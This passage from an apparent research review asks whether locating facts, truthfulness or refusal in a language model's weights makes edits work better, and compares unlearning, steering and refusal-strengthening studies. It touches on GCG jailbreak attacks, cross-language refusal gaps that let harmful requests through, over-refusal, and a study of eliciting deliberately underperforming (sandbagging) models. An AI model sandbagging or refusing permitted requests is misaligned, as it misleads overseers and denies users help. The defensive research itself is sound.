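Boglioni and colleagues tested how precisely unlearning methods change the weights that store the targeted information. They scored each weight by how much, or in which direction, unlearning had changed it, and computed the AUC for using these scores to distinguish storage weights from the rest. For three existing methods, the AUC was between 0.500 and 0.516 in both models and for all four kinds of personal detail, hardly better than guessing. These methods included AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, and MemFlex, which also tries to locate the relevant weights. OracleGrad, a simple method that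 the researchers restricted to the true storage weights, had an AUC of about 0.91.

Changing the answers did not require this precision. When the 7-billion-parameter model had to forget email addresses, MemFlex, whose AUC was 0.500, and OracleGrad gave identical results on the main test. With both methods, only 1.6% of the tokens in the model's answers still matched the forgotten addresses, while every token matched for the details it was meant to keep. However, MemFlex made the model much less confident in the details it retained.

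The differences were larger when the researchers tried to bring the knowledge back. They fine-tuned each model on the details of other people, then questioned it 200 times about each person it was meant to have forgotten. For email addresses, much of the forgotten information returned after MemFlex and AlphaEdit, less after SimNPO (which trains the whole model), and least after OracleGrad. But SimNPO matched OracleGrad on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and in the larger model no phone numbers returned after MemFlex.

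Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make removal more robust. Their experiment doesn't isolate targeting, because OracleGrad also has a different training objective from the other methods, and they didn't test a version restricted to random weights. Confining the change to any small set of weights might have helped as much. Lee and colleagues included that control and found no benefit from targeting the true site, but they did not try to bring the knowledge back. Settling the matter would require running OracleGrad on the true weights and on equally many random ones, then comparing the leaks.

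The overlap between a model's representations of different subjects may predict collateral damage better than location does. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models on Wikipedia so that their representations of biology and of other subjects overlapped to different degrees. They then applied three unlearning methods to biology without specifying where it was stored. At the same level of forgetting, the models with the least overlap lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the model with the most overlap under two of the methods, and about three quarters as much under the third. The training that reduced overlap also concentrated biology in a small part of the network, so overlap was not the only difference between the models, but the gain did not depend on targeting a known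 location.

### From facts to refusal

Whether location helped depended on how researchers found it and what they counted as success. A fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would change the answer. Knowing exactly which weights stored a fact didn't improve forgetting as measured by the model's answers. Location looked more useful when researchers changed the question format or tried to recover the knowledge. In those tests, the lookup stage was a much better site than the components with the largest effect on the output. But nobody has yet shown that removal lasts longer at a located site than at a properly tuned random site of the same size.

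Repairing refusal mostly means adding or strengthening a response, so the results on amplifying and inserting facts are more relevant than those on removing them. They are also less favourable to premise 3. The removal experiments still suggest a risk. The MLP blocks that write refusal resemble the extraction stage, since both act directly on the output. A patch there might work for plainly worded requests but fail for those in another language or format, much as the output-traced edits failed on multiple-choice questions. However, editing an earlier site may achieve little if the model already recognises the harm, so the comparison with facts could also suggest the wrong place to edit.

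Refusal also lacks the clear target that a fact provides. ROME can build its key, k*, from the name of one subject, and researchers can check a few similar subjects for side effects. Harmful requests don't share a name, and a patch has to cover wordings that nobody has tried yet. It also has to leave alone harmless requests that share much of their language with harmful ones, so overlap between representations is a more serious problem than when editing a fact about a single landmark.

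The choice of layer may also matter more for refusal than for facts. ROME could rewrite facts in almost any layer of GPT-J except the last, whereas COAI Research could strongly steer refusal in gpt-oss-20b only in layers 12 to 17. Steering is not weight editing, but if edits to refusal are as sensitive to depth as steering is, a poor choice of layer would weaken them more than it weakened edits to facts.

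## Whether a successful edit shows that the location was right

Researchers also argue in the opposite direction, from a successful edit to a location. They change a component, see the behaviour change as they intended, and conclude that the behaviour is located there. *Steer2Edit* contains a recent example. Its best edits for safety and truthfulness changed a few attention heads, while its best edits for shorter reasoning changed MLP neurons across many layers. The paper takes this as confirmation that different types of component encode these behaviours. Written out, the inference is:

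A. An edit confined to site S changed the behaviour as intended.

B. An edit confined to S could not have done so unless S carried the behaviour.

Conclusion: S carries the behaviour.

Researchers can check premise A by testing the edited model. Premise B fails because an edit can make a component do something it never did before, and later layers respond to a suitable addition to the residual stream wherever it comes from. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested premise B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They made the evidence for one location look as strong as possible, then tried the same kind of edit at random locations.

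### Steering the chosen heads

Wang and Veitch started with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), an existing method for making a model more truthful. They applied it to Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), they fitted a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones using the head's output at the last token. They chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes as the supposed location of truthfulness.

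The method then steers each chosen head while the model writes:

new output = o + ασu

Here o is the head's normal output, u is its difference-in-means direction from false answers to true ones, σ measures how much the output normally varies along u, and α sets the strength. Adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as adding a constant to the weights, so we can treat this as a simple edit.

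Judge models rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Wang and Veitch multiplied the two ratings because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying almost nothing. Steering the chosen heads produced much higher scores than steering 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Many studies would have ended with this comparison.

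### Training an edit at each site

Steering with averages is only one of the edits that someone could make at a head. Wang and Veitch argue that a fair test of a location needs the best possible edit there, which they approximated by training one. They paired true and false answers to the same question and used IPO, a form of preference tuning. For each pair, training reduces

loss = (g − 1/(2τ))²

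where g = log (P_new(true) / P_old(true)) − log (P_new(false) / P_old(false)).

P_old and P_new are the probabilities of an answer before and after the edit, so g measures how much the true answer has gained on the false one. The constant τ sets the target for g. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the true answer should gain on the false one by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. A larger gain would increase the loss again.

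The edit is a rank-one change to W, the matrix that turns the outputs of all the heads in a layer into the attention block's addition to the residual stream. Its effect is

new stream = old stream + (a · o)Wb

where o now contains the outputs of every head in the layer. Training sets both a and b. The vector b determines what the edit adds, and a determines how much, depending on what the heads are currently producing. To confine the edit to certain heads, the researchers set b to zero for all the others.

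Wang and Veitch first trained this edit in every layer, without restricting it to particular heads, and used the result as their estimate of the best achievable performance. They describe this as training the full model, although the MLP blocks stayed fixed. It gave much better combinations of truthfulness and informativeness than steering. Training an edit at only the 16 chosen heads worked about as well. But edits trained at the random heads that had failed in the steering test often worked just as well, so the success at the chosen heads doesn't show that truthfulness is located there.

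Editing sixteen heads might give enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so the researchers trained a separate edit at each of 24 randomly chosen heads. Five of these edits performed as well as the unrestricted edit, and none of those five heads had high probing accuracy. If the sample is typical, editing any one of about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well, so a successful edit at one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there.

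The choice of head still mattered, because the other 19 did worse, but probing accuracy was a poor way to find the good ones. The edits were also only partly local, because the restriction applies to b but not to a. An edit at one head can therefore depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer. The experiment shows that many heads are good places to add a correction, but not that each has the information needed to decide when to apply it.

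### Why the first comparison misled

Wang and Veitch suggest that the steering test favoured the chosen heads because the same statistics were used to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors. When a head's outputs differ clearly between true and false answers, the probe is accurate and the difference between the two average outputs makes a usable steering vector. At a head where the probe does badly, that difference is mostly noise, so steering along it achieves little.

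Suppose each head outputs only two numbers. At head A, the first number is higher for true answers, and later layers make the model more truthful when it rises. At head B, the second number has this effect on later layers, but its average is the same for true and false answers. Steering along the difference in averages therefore works at A and fails at B. Training can learn to raise the second number at B, and may then work equally well at both heads.

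Other studies confirm that steering with averages is often a weak edit. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared vectors extracted from activations with trained ones, for 9 behaviours in 18 models. The extracted vectors came close to the trained ones only for writing in bullet points (0.88 against 0.89). For answering in French, like a pirate or like a grumpy critic, they did no better than the unmodified model, while the trained vectors scored 0.19 to 0.43. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) introduces RADIANT, another method for choosing and changing heads, and swaps its parts with those of ITI on TruthfulQA. RADIANT's intervention scored higher at the heads that ITI selected (36.66) than ITI's intervention did at the heads that RADIANT selected (26.88).

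Probe accuracy sometimes predicts where steering works. In the speech models that *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) examined, the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the best result from steering it was 0.64 in one setup and almost exactly zero in another. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) reports that layers that separate two classes well are often among the best to steer, but that in open-ended writing this depends on the method for computing the steering vector. One would expect this dependence if part of the agreement between class separation and steering success comes from shared statistics.

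With trained edits in Alpaca-7B, the chosen heads kept one advantage over random heads: slightly better multiple-choice scores, though the difference was smaller than with steering. These scores compare the probabilities of supplied answers, and a model can give the true answer a higher probability than the others without being likely to write any of them. Wang and Veitch suggest that the chosen heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, but they don't consider the evidence rigorous. Refusal edits could show a similar gap between scores and written responses if researchers chose the site by the relative probability of a fixed refusal and then judged the edit by what the model wrote.

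### How an edit can succeed in the wrong place

In a study of factual recall, Makelov and colleagues found directions inside MLP blocks along which a patch changed the city a model named for a landmark, although patching the whole activation had almost no effect. They also showed that for such a patch, there is a rank-one weight edit with the same effect at that token. An edit like ROME's can therefore succeed by activating a normally dormant path. This may be why Hase and colleagues could rewrite facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

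An edit's success can also depend mostly on what later layers do with it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a vector for the capital-naming task at layer 4 of a Llama model produced the right capital 88% of the time. This doesn't show that layer 4 stores the capitals, because the 28 layers after it had to turn that vector into the name of a city.

### Truthfulness, an old model and newer tests

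Truthfulness may be spread more widely than refusal, so we can't infer from the experiment how often premise B fails for refusal, but it does show that the premise isn't generally true. Anyone who relies on the premise for refusal needs separate evidence, such as edits at control sites.

Alpaca-7B is also a small model from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a newer one. But the method tested in the experiment is still in use. *REAL* (2025) describes choosing heads with linear probes as a widely adopted approach, and *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) uses it as a baseline on Qwen3.5-9B, steering 6 of 128 heads.

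Some newer results favour located sites. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) selects heads by their direct contribution to the output when instructions conflict. Steering a random half of all heads worked much worse and made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often, and steering only the unselected heads was worse still. But this comparison, like the first test on Alpaca, used one fixed kind of steering rather than training an edit at each site. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) provides stronger evidence. In a 24-billion and a 32-billion-parameter model told to underperform, even a learned intervention worked better on selected heads than on random ones. Training an edit at each site therefore doesn't always remove the advantage of a located one.

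Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, obtained mixed results in five newer models. They studied agents that ask a clarifying question when the request is already clear. Changing the activation along one learned direction, at a site chosen on training data, made the models act directly in 72% to 100% of held-out cases. Random directions almost never did, but the researchers tested them only with a milder version of the edit. With that version, even the learned direction made four of the models act directly in only 12% to 20% of cases.

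They then trained two weight edits per model on the same corrections, one confined to the layers around the effective site and one covering all layers. The confined edit was reliably better only in Qwen2.5-3B, where it cut a simulated supervisor's workload by about 85% and the model still asked questions when it needed to. In three other models the all-layer edit was better, and in the fifth the confined edit passed on some runs and failed on others. The researchers had written down two rules in advance for predicting which edit would be better, and both failed. So a site may be a poor place to change the weights even if changing the activations there works very well. They did not train an edit confined to an equally large group of layers elsewhere, so their results don't show whether the located layers were better than other layers.

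### What the unedited model does

A defender of localization can still make a weaker claim, that the located site is where the unedited model does its computing, whether or not it is the best place to edit. Randomly chosen heads that work after training don't refute this claim. An intervention's effect doesn't establish it either, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* with an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain stops the bird from singing normally, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing affects song partly by disrupting other circuits.

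Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a more direct test. They patch the entire state at a site, which involves no training and transfers only what the network computed there, and compare the effect with that of a trained direction at the same site. In six small models, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites, but the trained direction still moved the output at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the change from replacing the whole input, but researchers who looked only at trained directions could have mistaken many of these sites for part of the model's own computation.

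Untrained differences between averages behaved better, with a total effect 0.88 times that of copying the whole state, excluding one task where the comparison did not apply. A weak edit may therefore be the better guide to what a model normally does, because no training was used to find other ways to produce the result. If so, ITI's chosen heads could play some part in how Alpaca handles true and false statements even though they are not the best place to edit. This is only a possibility, since Tanyel and Ayvaz studied base models and patches between runs, and say that their numbers don't carry over to steering or weight edits.

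### Comparing the best edit at each site

To decide where to repair a model, researchers should compare the best available edit at each site instead of applying one fixed edit everywhere:

value of a site = highest score among the edits confined to it

benefit of locating = value of the located site − value of a control site

For truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, this benefit looked large with steering and fell to about zero with trained edits.

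Researchers can't be certain they have found the best edit, but they can give every site the same data, number of trainable weights and amount of tuning. They should also tune each site separately, as the best settings may differ; Wang and Veitch used a learning rate 20 times as high for a single head as for all heads together. Researchers also need several control sites. In one experiment, 5 of 24 heads succeeded, so a comparison with one random head could have had either result. For refusal, the score also has to count over-refusal and lost capability.

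A developer who can only steer with averages should still prefer the heads that the probes chose, because they worked better with that method. But that advantage depends on the method as well as the heads, and it may disappear once the developer can train the edit.

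## Adding refusal: located components compared with other sites

Researchers have tried to strengthen refusal by training, deleting, amplifying and damping the components they had linked to it. These experiments use refusal itself to test premise 3, that the site that carries refusal is the best place to change it. A successful edit isn't enough to support the premise, since edits at randomly chosen heads could also make Alpaca-7B more truthful. Testing it requires comparing these edits with edits elsewhere in the same model, and measuring over-refusal and damage to other abilities for both.

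### Training the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring components

Circuit-restricted weight arithmetic changes only the parts of the MLP blocks that score highest for refusal. Its developers tested it on six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, making a separate edit for each of five categories of request: crime, hate speech, sexual content, health advice and legal advice. They counted refusing the health and legal requests as success, although these requests are not harmful in the usual sense. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B refused only 12.2% of the health requests and 4.4% of the legal ones, and many companies would want it to answer the rest.

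The method first scores the components. Each harmless prompt, such as a request for three adjectives that describe a day, has a counterpart in every category, such as a request for three words for plotting a heist. For each component, the method estimates

score ≈ (output on one prompt − output on the other) · (average gradient)

This method takes the gradient of the model's preference for refusing over complying and averages it over several steps between the two prompts, rather than taking it at a single point as the simplest kind of attribution does. Averaging helps when the preference does not change linearly between the prompts.

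A component in this method is one of the 4,096 numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, together with the weights that produce it. The version used for the results below ranks the components in all layers except the first and keeps the top 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it keeps 25,395 of 126,976 components, mostly in layers 1 to 6 and the last layer.

The method then trains two copies of the model on the category's requests, changing only the weights of the selected components. One copy learns to respond with stock refusals and the other with the opposite response. The edited model is

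θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₊ and θ₋ for the two copies, and α for the strength of the edit. The subtraction cancels whatever both copies learned, such as a habit of opening with a stock phrase. What remains is mostly the difference between refusing and complying. Harmless prompts help to choose the components but play no part in this training.

The most important control repeats the procedure on the lowest-scoring components, with the same number of components, the same data and the same α. A second control trains all the MLP output weights. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of the category's requests that the model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless requests that it refused.

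| Model and category | Unedited | Lowest-scoring | All MLP output weights | Highest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, crime | 42.2 / 1.2 | 65.0 / 1.2 | 86.0 / 15.4 | 83.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hate speech | 61.8 / 1.4 | 74.6 / 1.0 | 79.6 / 0.8 | 83.6 / 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, health | 12.2 / 1.2 | 19.0 / 0.8 | 49.2 / 13.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 4.4 / 1.2 | 18.8 / 1.6 | 46.8 / 7.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 |
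| Llama-3.1-8B, sexual | 8.4 / 1.2 | 46.2 / 1.8 | 63.6 / 3.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 79.8 / 2.8 | 83.0 / 3.0 | 90.8 / 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, hate speech | 64.6 / 0.4 | 87.0 / 0.6 | 85.0 / 1.0 | 91.0 / 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, health | 4.6 / 0.4 | 62.6 / 26.4 | 52.4 / 12.4 | 52.2 / 9.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, legal | 1.0 / 0.4 | 27.2 / 8.2 | 34.0 / 6.4 | 36.8 / 11.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual | 8.0 / 0.4 | 70.6 / 3.2 | 75.0 / 3.4 | 74.2 / 3.2 |

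In Llama, editing the highest-scoring components produced about 20 points more refusal, on average, than editing the lowest-scoring ones. It also produced more over-refusal in four of the five categories. In Gemma the average advantage was less than 4 points. The located components were clearly better, meaning better on one measure and no worse on the other, in only three of the ten rows: hate speech in Llama, and crime and sexual content in Gemma.

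Editing the lowest-scoring components raised Gemma's refusal of sexual requests from 8.0% to 70.6%, although the scores had marked these components as the least relevant to refusal. The developers conclude that their scores identify causally relevant components rather than an arbitrary subset, but they base this on the Llama results. They also state that editing the lowest-scoring components produced substantial refusal only for crime and hate speech, which the unedited model already handled fairly well, but Gemma's figures for health and sexual content contradict this.

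Gemma's health results are the best evidence that knowing where refusal is located can make an edit more selective. Editing the lowest-scoring components raised the refusal rate on health requests 10 points higher than editing the located ones did, but it also made the model refuse more than a quarter of harmless prompts. Editing the located components kept refusals of harmless prompts below 10%.

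Using the same α for both sites doesn't make the comparison fair, because the same multiplier can have a large effect on one set of weights and a small effect on another. In four of the five Llama categories, the edit to the lowest-scoring components looks like a weaker version of the located edit, with less refusal of both target and harmless requests, and a larger α might have removed the difference. Changing the strength does affect refusal. In another test on Gemma-3-4B, the model with the located edit for sexual content refused 88.2% of target requests and 6.4% of harmless ones, compared with 74.2% and 3.2% in the table. A fair test would try several strengths at each site and compare the sites at equal over-refusal.

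Each edit used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. A supplementary table gives different figures for the located edits in Llama-3.1-8B, apparently from another set-up: 75.0% instead of 83.6% for crime, and 35.8% instead of 51.4% for health. Many of the differences between sites are smaller than these gaps.

Training all the MLP output weights is a demanding comparison because it tests whether selecting components is necessary at all. The developers emphasise the crime category in Llama, where selection reduced over-refusal from 15.4% to 2.6% and lowered refusal by only 2.4 points. In the other rows, selection reduced over-refusal by at most 3 points, and it raised over-refusal by 3.4 points for sexual content in Llama and by 4.8 points for legal advice in Gemma.

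The edits' effect on requests from outside the training data differed between models. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 requests in 44 categories that a model might be expected to refuse, the edits to Llama-3.1-8B raised refusal from 75.0% to between 88.4% and 96.4%. In Gemma-3-12B, all five edits lowered refusal, from 62.3% to between 38.0% and 52.5%, even though the components had been located separately in each model. Gemma's edit for sexual content reduced refusal of the benchmark's sexual requests from 72.5% to 27.5%, though it had increased refusal on the developers' own test prompts.

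Selectivity can also come from the training data. *NeST* (2026) trains only selected neurons, grouped into clusters that share an update, and freezes the rest of the model. Its training data pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. If the trained model still answers harmless requests, that may be due as much to these examples as to the choice of neurons. Separating the two effects would require repeating the same training at a control site.

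### Deleting rows that work against refusal

A developer can also add refusal without training anything, by removing whatever holds it back. Eswar and colleagues, whose tests of scoring methods showed that a stable ranking can be wrong, used the same technique of deleting matrix rows to make models refuse more. A row is the set of weights that produces one number in a matrix's output. They looked for rows that push the model towards complying, and more so on harmful prompts than on harmless ones:

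priority = (push towards complying on harmful prompts − push on harmless prompts) − λ × (importance for ordinary text)

They replaced each measure with the row's rank within its layer. The last term, weighted by λ, protects rows that the model needs for general language. They then set the highest-priority rows to zero. For each category, they tried 36 combinations of λ and the number of rows set to zero. Among the combinations that kept over-refusal and perplexity under fixed limits, they reported the one with the most refusal.

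For hate speech and crime in Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the rows chosen by the best scoring methods raised refusal to between 82% and 95%. Before the edit, the model refused 49% of hate speech requests. The edited model refused at most 8% of harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones. Deleting random rows, with the same search over settings, never produced more than 38% refusal in any category. Choosing rows by their average activation cut refusal of hate speech to 12%.

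These random deletions could have failed because they fell in the wrong layers. Eswar and colleagues therefore compared deleting the rows chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with deleting the same number of random rows in each layer. LRP is an attribution method that passes scores backwards from the output through each layer.

| Category | Refusal, chosen rows deleted | Refusal, random rows in the same layers deleted |
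|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The right-hand column averages three random selections. Choosing the right layers wasn't enough, at least for this scoring method in this model, the only combination the researchers tested this way. But the medical and legal figures come from models with about 10% of their rows deleted. Deleting that many rows reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, to zero or close to it, whether the researchers chose the rows by attribution or at random. Because both sets of models were so badly damaged, comparing them is weak evidence about where to repair a working model.

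Even the more successful edits made the model worse in other ways. Those for hate speech and crime reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 22 to 34 percentage points. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, over-refusal rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The earlier figure of at most 8% came from much easier harmless prompts. Some of the rows that this method deletes may be the ones that let a model answer harmless requests with alarming wording. Weakening an opposing component carries this risk.

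Different sets of rows also produced good scores. LRP and Integrated Gradients both produced refusal, but their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3% to 6% (rows in both sets divided by rows in either). Two random sets would overlap by about 0.5%. Which method did better depended on the model. Integrated Gradients did better in 9 of 10 comparisons in the two smallest Llama models, while each method did better in half the categories in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

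Deleting random rows failed here, but training the lowest-scoring components worked well in Gemma. Both results can hold because deletion can only remove what a row already does. A row that doesn't oppose refusal has nothing useful to remove, but training might teach it to produce refusal. Eswar and colleagues have good evidence that location matters for deleting rows, but this doesn't establish that it matters as much for edits in general.

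### Amplifying a detection and refusal circuit

Instead of removing opposition, one can amplify the components that detect harm or produce refusal. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, did this in six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. To find heads that detect harm, they used 51 pairs of prompts that differed in as little as one word, such as "bomb" and "model", and computed

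detection score = average of (attention to the changed word in the harmful prompt − attention to it in the harmless prompt)

where the attention is that of the prompt's last token. They also computed a refusal direction from the model's responses to these prompts. Heads whose outputs point strongly along that direction are "refusal heads", and MLP neurons that do the same are "safety neurons". The edit multiplies the output weights of the top 3% of each kind of head by 2, and those of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. It needs no training.

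To check that the two kinds of head are connected, Chu and colleagues copied the detection heads' outputs from a harmless prompt into the run on its harmful partner. They measured the share of the difference in the refusal heads' signal that this removed. The table shows that share next to the percentage of safe responses to GCG, an automated attack that appends an optimised string to a harmful request.

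| Model | Share of refusal heads' signal removed | Safe, unedited | Safe, detection heads amplified | Safe, refusal heads amplified | Safe, safety neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 72% | 97% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 55% | 68% | 75% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 40% | 79% | 65% | 66% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 27% | 52% | 46% | 88% |
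| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 53% | 91% | 88% | 91% |

Every edit helped, but the evidence for a pathway did not predict which edit would help most. In Llama 3, patching the detection heads had almost no effect on the refusal heads, yet amplifying the detection heads raised safety by 25 points. In Guanaco, patching the detection heads removed nearly a third of the signal, but amplifying them added only 2 points. The best stage to edit also varied by model. Amplifying detection heads worked best in Mistral and targeting safety neurons did in Qwen2.5, while the choice made little difference in Llama 3 and Qwen3.

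The researchers then chose the best combination for each model, made the change permanent and reran the attack on the edited models so that it could adapt to them. The average safety rate rose from 43.2% to 69.7%. Average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by about 2 points. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals increased in five of the six models, for example from 31.6% to 48.3% in Mistral. In the sixth, Llama 2, they fell from 69.4% to 64.2%.

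Chu and colleagues used random controls when they removed components, but not when they amplified them. Removing the detection heads or safety neurons sharply reduced the refusal heads' signal, while removing the same number of random components hardly changed it, on average over ten samples. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the located components. To show that they are the right ones to amplify, the researchers would have needed to double a random 3% of heads as well. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the gain in safety depended on which heads were doubled.

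They compared their edit with defences that do not require locating components. On three of the models, SmoothLLM, which runs the model on altered copies of each prompt, reached an average safety rate of 97%, against 98% for the edit. On Llama 3, a form of adversarial training reached 100%, against 99% for the edit. Locating components was therefore not necessary for a strong defence, though it gave one that required no training and no extra computation when running the model.

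Amplifying the same components further eventually made the models less safe. With both kinds of head at twice their normal strength, Llama 3 gave safe responses to 99% of the attack prompts. At four times, it did so for only 8%, far below the unedited model's rate. In Qwen3, tripling the strength of the detection heads and doubling that of the refusal heads was enough to reduce accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 72.6% to 43.5%. Amplifying more of the located circuit could also reduce safety, even at moderate strength. When Llama 3's safety neurons were amplified along with both kinds of head, its safety rate against a stronger attack fell from 89% to 27%.

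### Where Sarvam-30B detects harm and where it writes refusal

None of these studies compares the trade-offs of different ways to use a located circuit. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) does this for Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the main languages of India. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18, and all but the first use a mixture of experts. It often answers harmful requests in Indian languages when it would refuse the same requests in English. To find out why, the researchers translated pairs of harmful and harmless prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

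The model's activations seemed to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in every language. At layer 11, the difference-in-means direction between the two was nearly the same across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and the others. The separation was larger in English, where the distance between the harmful and harmless averages was 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages.

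The researchers then compared responses in which the model refused with responses in which it complied. The length of the difference vector grew from 2.2 at layer 4, an early layer, to 81.7 at layer 18, a late one. Its cosine similarity with the harm direction did not exceed 0.10 at any layer, so the two were nearly at right angles. This agrees with the separation between harm and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in other models. But a near-right angle doesn't show that the two processes are unconnected. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles, and later layers can turn a signal in one direction into a signal in another.

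Kompella and Mahajan used steering to show that the harm direction is connected to refusal. When they added the direction once, at layer 10, the log-probability of refusal words rose by 1.70 at that layer, measured by converting the residual stream there into token scores. The increase shrank to 0.62 by layer 14, and at the output the log-probability was 1.31 lower than without steering. When they added the direction at every step of the response, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%) but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13% of cases.

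Steering worked best at layers before the point where agreement across languages about harm was highest. In a separate comparison of layers, steering recovered refusal in 87% of cases at layer 5 and 93% at layer 8, but in only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Steering along the direction that separates refusals from other responses at the output worked in at most one of five cases, so the direction most closely tied to the final behaviour was the least useful one to add.

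### A writer, an opposing block and their prices

Kompella and Mahajan looked for the late components that write refusal by multiplying each block's activation by the gradient of the refusal score. In the last layer, the mixture-of-experts block scored +9.5, so it writes refusal, while the attention block scored −8.9, so it opposes it. All other layers scored close to zero. A second method, which divides the final refusal score among the blocks without using gradients, gave the same signs in the last layer. It also gave substantial scores to other late blocks, including −3.0 for the mixture-of-experts block one layer earlier.

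This leaves several ways to increase refusal. One can amplify the writer, damp the opposing block, or change only the attention heads that seem responsible for the opposition. The researchers measured recovery, the share of wrongly answered harmful prompts that the edited model refused, and they used perplexity to measure the damage to its language:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1/15 would have a perplexity of 15. Sarvam's perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text was about 15 before any change.

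| Change in the last layer | Recovery | Perplexity relative to the unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block at half strength | 0.54 | 1.09 |
| Attention block at a quarter of its strength | 0.37 | 1.92 |
| Mixture-of-experts block doubled | 0.50 (degraded output) | 2.16 |
| Its shared expert tripled | 0.00 | 23.7 |
| Edit along one direction in eight attention heads | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| Four attention heads removed | 0.00 | 0.94 |

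Halving the opposing block was the best of these changes. It raised perplexity from about 15 to about 16, and the model refused only 1 of 35 harmless prompts. Damping the block further produced less refusal and damaged the model much more. Doubling the writer raised perplexity to about 32 and degraded the text, so even when refusal returned, the refusals were not clean. Tripling the shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router, destroyed the model's fluency.

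The attribution scores didn't predict this result. If a block's effect grew in proportion to its strength, doubling the writer would add about 9.5 to the refusal score, while halving the opposing block would add about 4.5. Doubling the writer should then have recovered more refusals, but it recovered slightly fewer and did much more damage. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that amplifying a late block pushes activations outside the range the model normally produces. The size of the change may also explain part of the difference in damage, since doubling a block alters its output by twice as much as halving it. Increasing the writer's strength by half would have been a fairer comparison.

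The samples are too small to establish a precise trade-off between recovery and perplexity. The result for the doubled writer rests on six prompts, and the researchers measured recovery on different sets of prompts for different edits. They also did not report perplexity for steering at layer 10, so its recovery of 0.65 can't be compared directly with the recovery of 0.54, for which perplexity is known. The perplexity test used English text, but the repair is meant for Indian languages, so an edit could damage Hindi or Tamil without raising the measured perplexity.

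The results for single heads need particular caution. The edited models refused no more often than the unedited one, which refused 3% of these prompts, but most of their responses reached the length limit before the model had either refused or complied. In the damping test, by contrast, the researchers let the model finish. The single-head test may therefore have missed an effect. If the edits had no effect, one explanation is that the opposition comes from many of the block's more than 60 heads, so changing four or eight leaves most of it in place.

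The successful edit also lacks a control, because the researchers do not report what happens when they halve an attention block in another layer. The near-zero scores elsewhere suggest that this would do little, but the lowest-scoring components in Gemma also looked irrelevant, and editing them had an effect. The random direction used for steering is a better control, although it tests the choice of direction and not the choice of layer.

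Differences between languages also complicate editing individual experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. The overlap between the English list and those for the Indian languages (shared experts divided by all experts in either list) averaged 0.43 at layer 11 but 0.03 at layer 18, no better than chance. Strengthening the late experts on the English list might therefore do nothing for a request in Tamil, while an earlier change could affect every language.

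### What carried over to Qwen3-30B

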